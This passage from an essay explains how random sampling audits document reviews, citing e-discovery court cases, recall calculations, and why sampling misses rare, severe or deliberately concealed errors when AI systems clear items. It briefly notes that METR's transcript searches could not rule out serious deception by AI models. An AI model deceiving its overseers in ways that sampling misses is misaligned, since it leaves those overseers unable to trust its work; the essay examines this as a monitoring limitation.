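Courts have accepted a similar arrangement since before language models were useful. In American and English lawsuits, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, which may mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers used to rely too confidently on keyword searches and their own reading. A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron examined a case with about 40,000 documents. Sampling showed that the lawyers' searches had found about a fifth of the relevant documents, although the lawyers believed they had found at least three quarters.

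In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of software to sort about three million emails in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex-discrimination case. Lawyers labelled some emails as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learned from these labels and ranked the rest. Lawyers were then to read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected. A sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about 2 points at 95% confidence.

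Lawyers can use such a sample to estimate the software's recall. Suppose that a company has a million documents, and that the software, followed by human reading, finds 80,000 relevant ones. The software rejected 900,000. Lawyers read 2,400 of the rejected documents and find 48 that are relevant, or 2%. That implies about 18,000 missed documents, so

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 18,000) ≈ 82%.

A low error rate among the rejected documents doesn't guarantee high recall. If the review had found only 5,000 relevant documents, and 1% of the rejected ones were relevant, it would have missed 9,000 and its recall would be 36%. Likewise, if an auditor reports only that "fewer than 1% of cleared items contain errors", the AI may still have missed most of the errors.

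In a 2018 order in a price-fixing case about chicken, a federal court in Illinois set out a more careful test. A subject expert would review 3,000 documents, including 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing how anyone had classified them before. This keeps the expert from simply copying the software's classifications. The order treated recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not enough to prove one.

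This precedent supports sampling, but a lawsuit has an opposing side that wants the missing documents, can challenge the method and may learn of a gap from a witness. Most audits lack this safeguard, and the client is usually happy for the auditor to find nothing. The courts also ask only for a reasonable search and accept that some relevant documents will be missed, which is tolerable only when no single document is likely to matter much.

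### Rare, severe and hidden errors

Sampling is a poor way to find a single serious error. If one of the 48,000 cleared invoices is fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to check 45,600 invoices. METR faced this difficulty when it looked for the most serious deception in its transcripts. The investigators wrote that their searches couldn't rule out much more serious examples, especially if there were only a few.

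An error rate also counts a £50 mistake and a £5 million one equally. Auditors can partly correct for this by sampling pounds instead of invoices. If every pound on the list has the same chance of selection, a £1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to be selected as a £1,000 one. They can also check every item above a certain size. Neither method will find a debt that the company left off its books, because both select only from items on the list.

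Deliberate concealment is worse, because a larger sample may not help. Suppose a manager has forged an invoice together with the matching order and delivery note. The AI clears the invoice because the documents agree, and a careful person reading the same documents will too. For this kind of error s is close to zero, so the limit of 1% / s becomes meaningless. If the allegations against Delve are true, people could have read 300 of its clients' audit reports and been unable to tell from any one of them whether the auditor had tested anything.

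The auditor then needs evidence that the forger didn't control. An auditor can write directly to the customer named on a suspicious invoice and ask what it owes, or ask the bank how much is in the account. An AI could send these requests and compare the replies, but the auditor still has to check that the replies came from the customer or the bank.
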